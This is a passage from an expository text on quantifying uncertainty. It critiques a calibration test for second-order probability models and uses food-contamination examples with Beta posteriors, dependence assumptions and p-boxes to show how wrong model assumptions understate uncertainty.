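The complaint about sampling therefore concerns certain learned models, while the last three rows apply to both.

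Hoarau's reply from June 2026, *Can We Trust Our Models?*, argues that people can trust second-order models locally if the models are "epistemically calibrated". To check this, a researcher groups all the cases for which a model gives the same second-order distribution. The model passes if the share of positive outcomes in each group equals the mean of that distribution. Hoarau proves that the variance of that distribution then equals the average squared gap between rates drawn from it and the true share in the group. Hoarau presents this as complementing the argument of Jiménez and colleagues, since a model can pass even though nobody can measure its bias in individual cases.

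The test is weaker than its name suggests. For any distribution of rates and any fixed number c,

average squared gap from c = variance + (mean − c)²

The gap equals the variance whenever the mean equals c, however wide the distribution is. Both Beta(3, 49) and Beta(30, 490) would pass if 5.8% of the next packs in their groups were contaminated. A model can therefore pass even when its epistemic uncertainty is far too large or too small. As with single forecasts, finding the right width requires several outcomes at the same underlying rate.

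The test is still useful for a plain Beta posterior. An assessor with records from many plants could pick out those with 2 positives in 50 packs and check whether 5.8% of their next packs were contaminated, as a flat prior predicts. If most plants are cleaner than that prior implies, the share will be lower and the prior will fail the test.

### When the model is wrong

A Beta posterior is calculated as if the assumptions of the Binomial were certain. If a laboratory tests 300 packs from one day's production and finds them all clean, a flat prior gives a posterior of Beta(1, 301), with a mean of 0.3% and a 95% upper limit of 1.0%.

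Now suppose that contamination occurs only on bad days, when 20% of packs are contaminated, independently of one another. The 300 clean packs show that this was a good day, but they tell us about only one day. A flat prior on the share of bad days becomes Beta(1, 2), so the plant's long-run contamination rate has a mean of 6.7% and a 95% upper limit of 15.5%. Finding no contamination in 3,000 packs on the same day would lower the first model's limit to 0.1% but leave the second model's at 15.5%.

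Wrong assumptions about how two quantities are related cause similar errors. If 5% of packs leave the plant contaminated and 20% of packs get warm on the way to the shop, then 1% are both contaminated and warm if the two are independent. If all the contaminated packs travel in a truck with a broken refrigerator, the figure is 5%, and if none of them get warm, it is zero. Knowing both rates exactly would not narrow this range. Ferson gives a case in which the chance of exceeding a limit is 6.5% under independence but anywhere from 0 to 25% without it. Finding no correlation isn't enough to justify the 6.5%, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

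Ferson reports that when several models are plausible, some analysts average the models' results, weighted by the evidence for each, while others consider it nonsensical to average mutually exclusive theories. Equal weights for the chicken plant's two models would give a mean rate of 3.5%, which is the right figure for a retailer who accepts the weights and wants the lowest expected cost. An assessor using a p-box would instead enclose both posteriors and report that the 95% upper limit is 1.0% under one model and 15.5% under the other.

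According to Ferson, p-boxes and second-order simulation can both cover model uncertainty if the list of candidate models is finite. An assessor who has never thought of bad days will leave them off the list and report an upper limit of 1.0% with either method.
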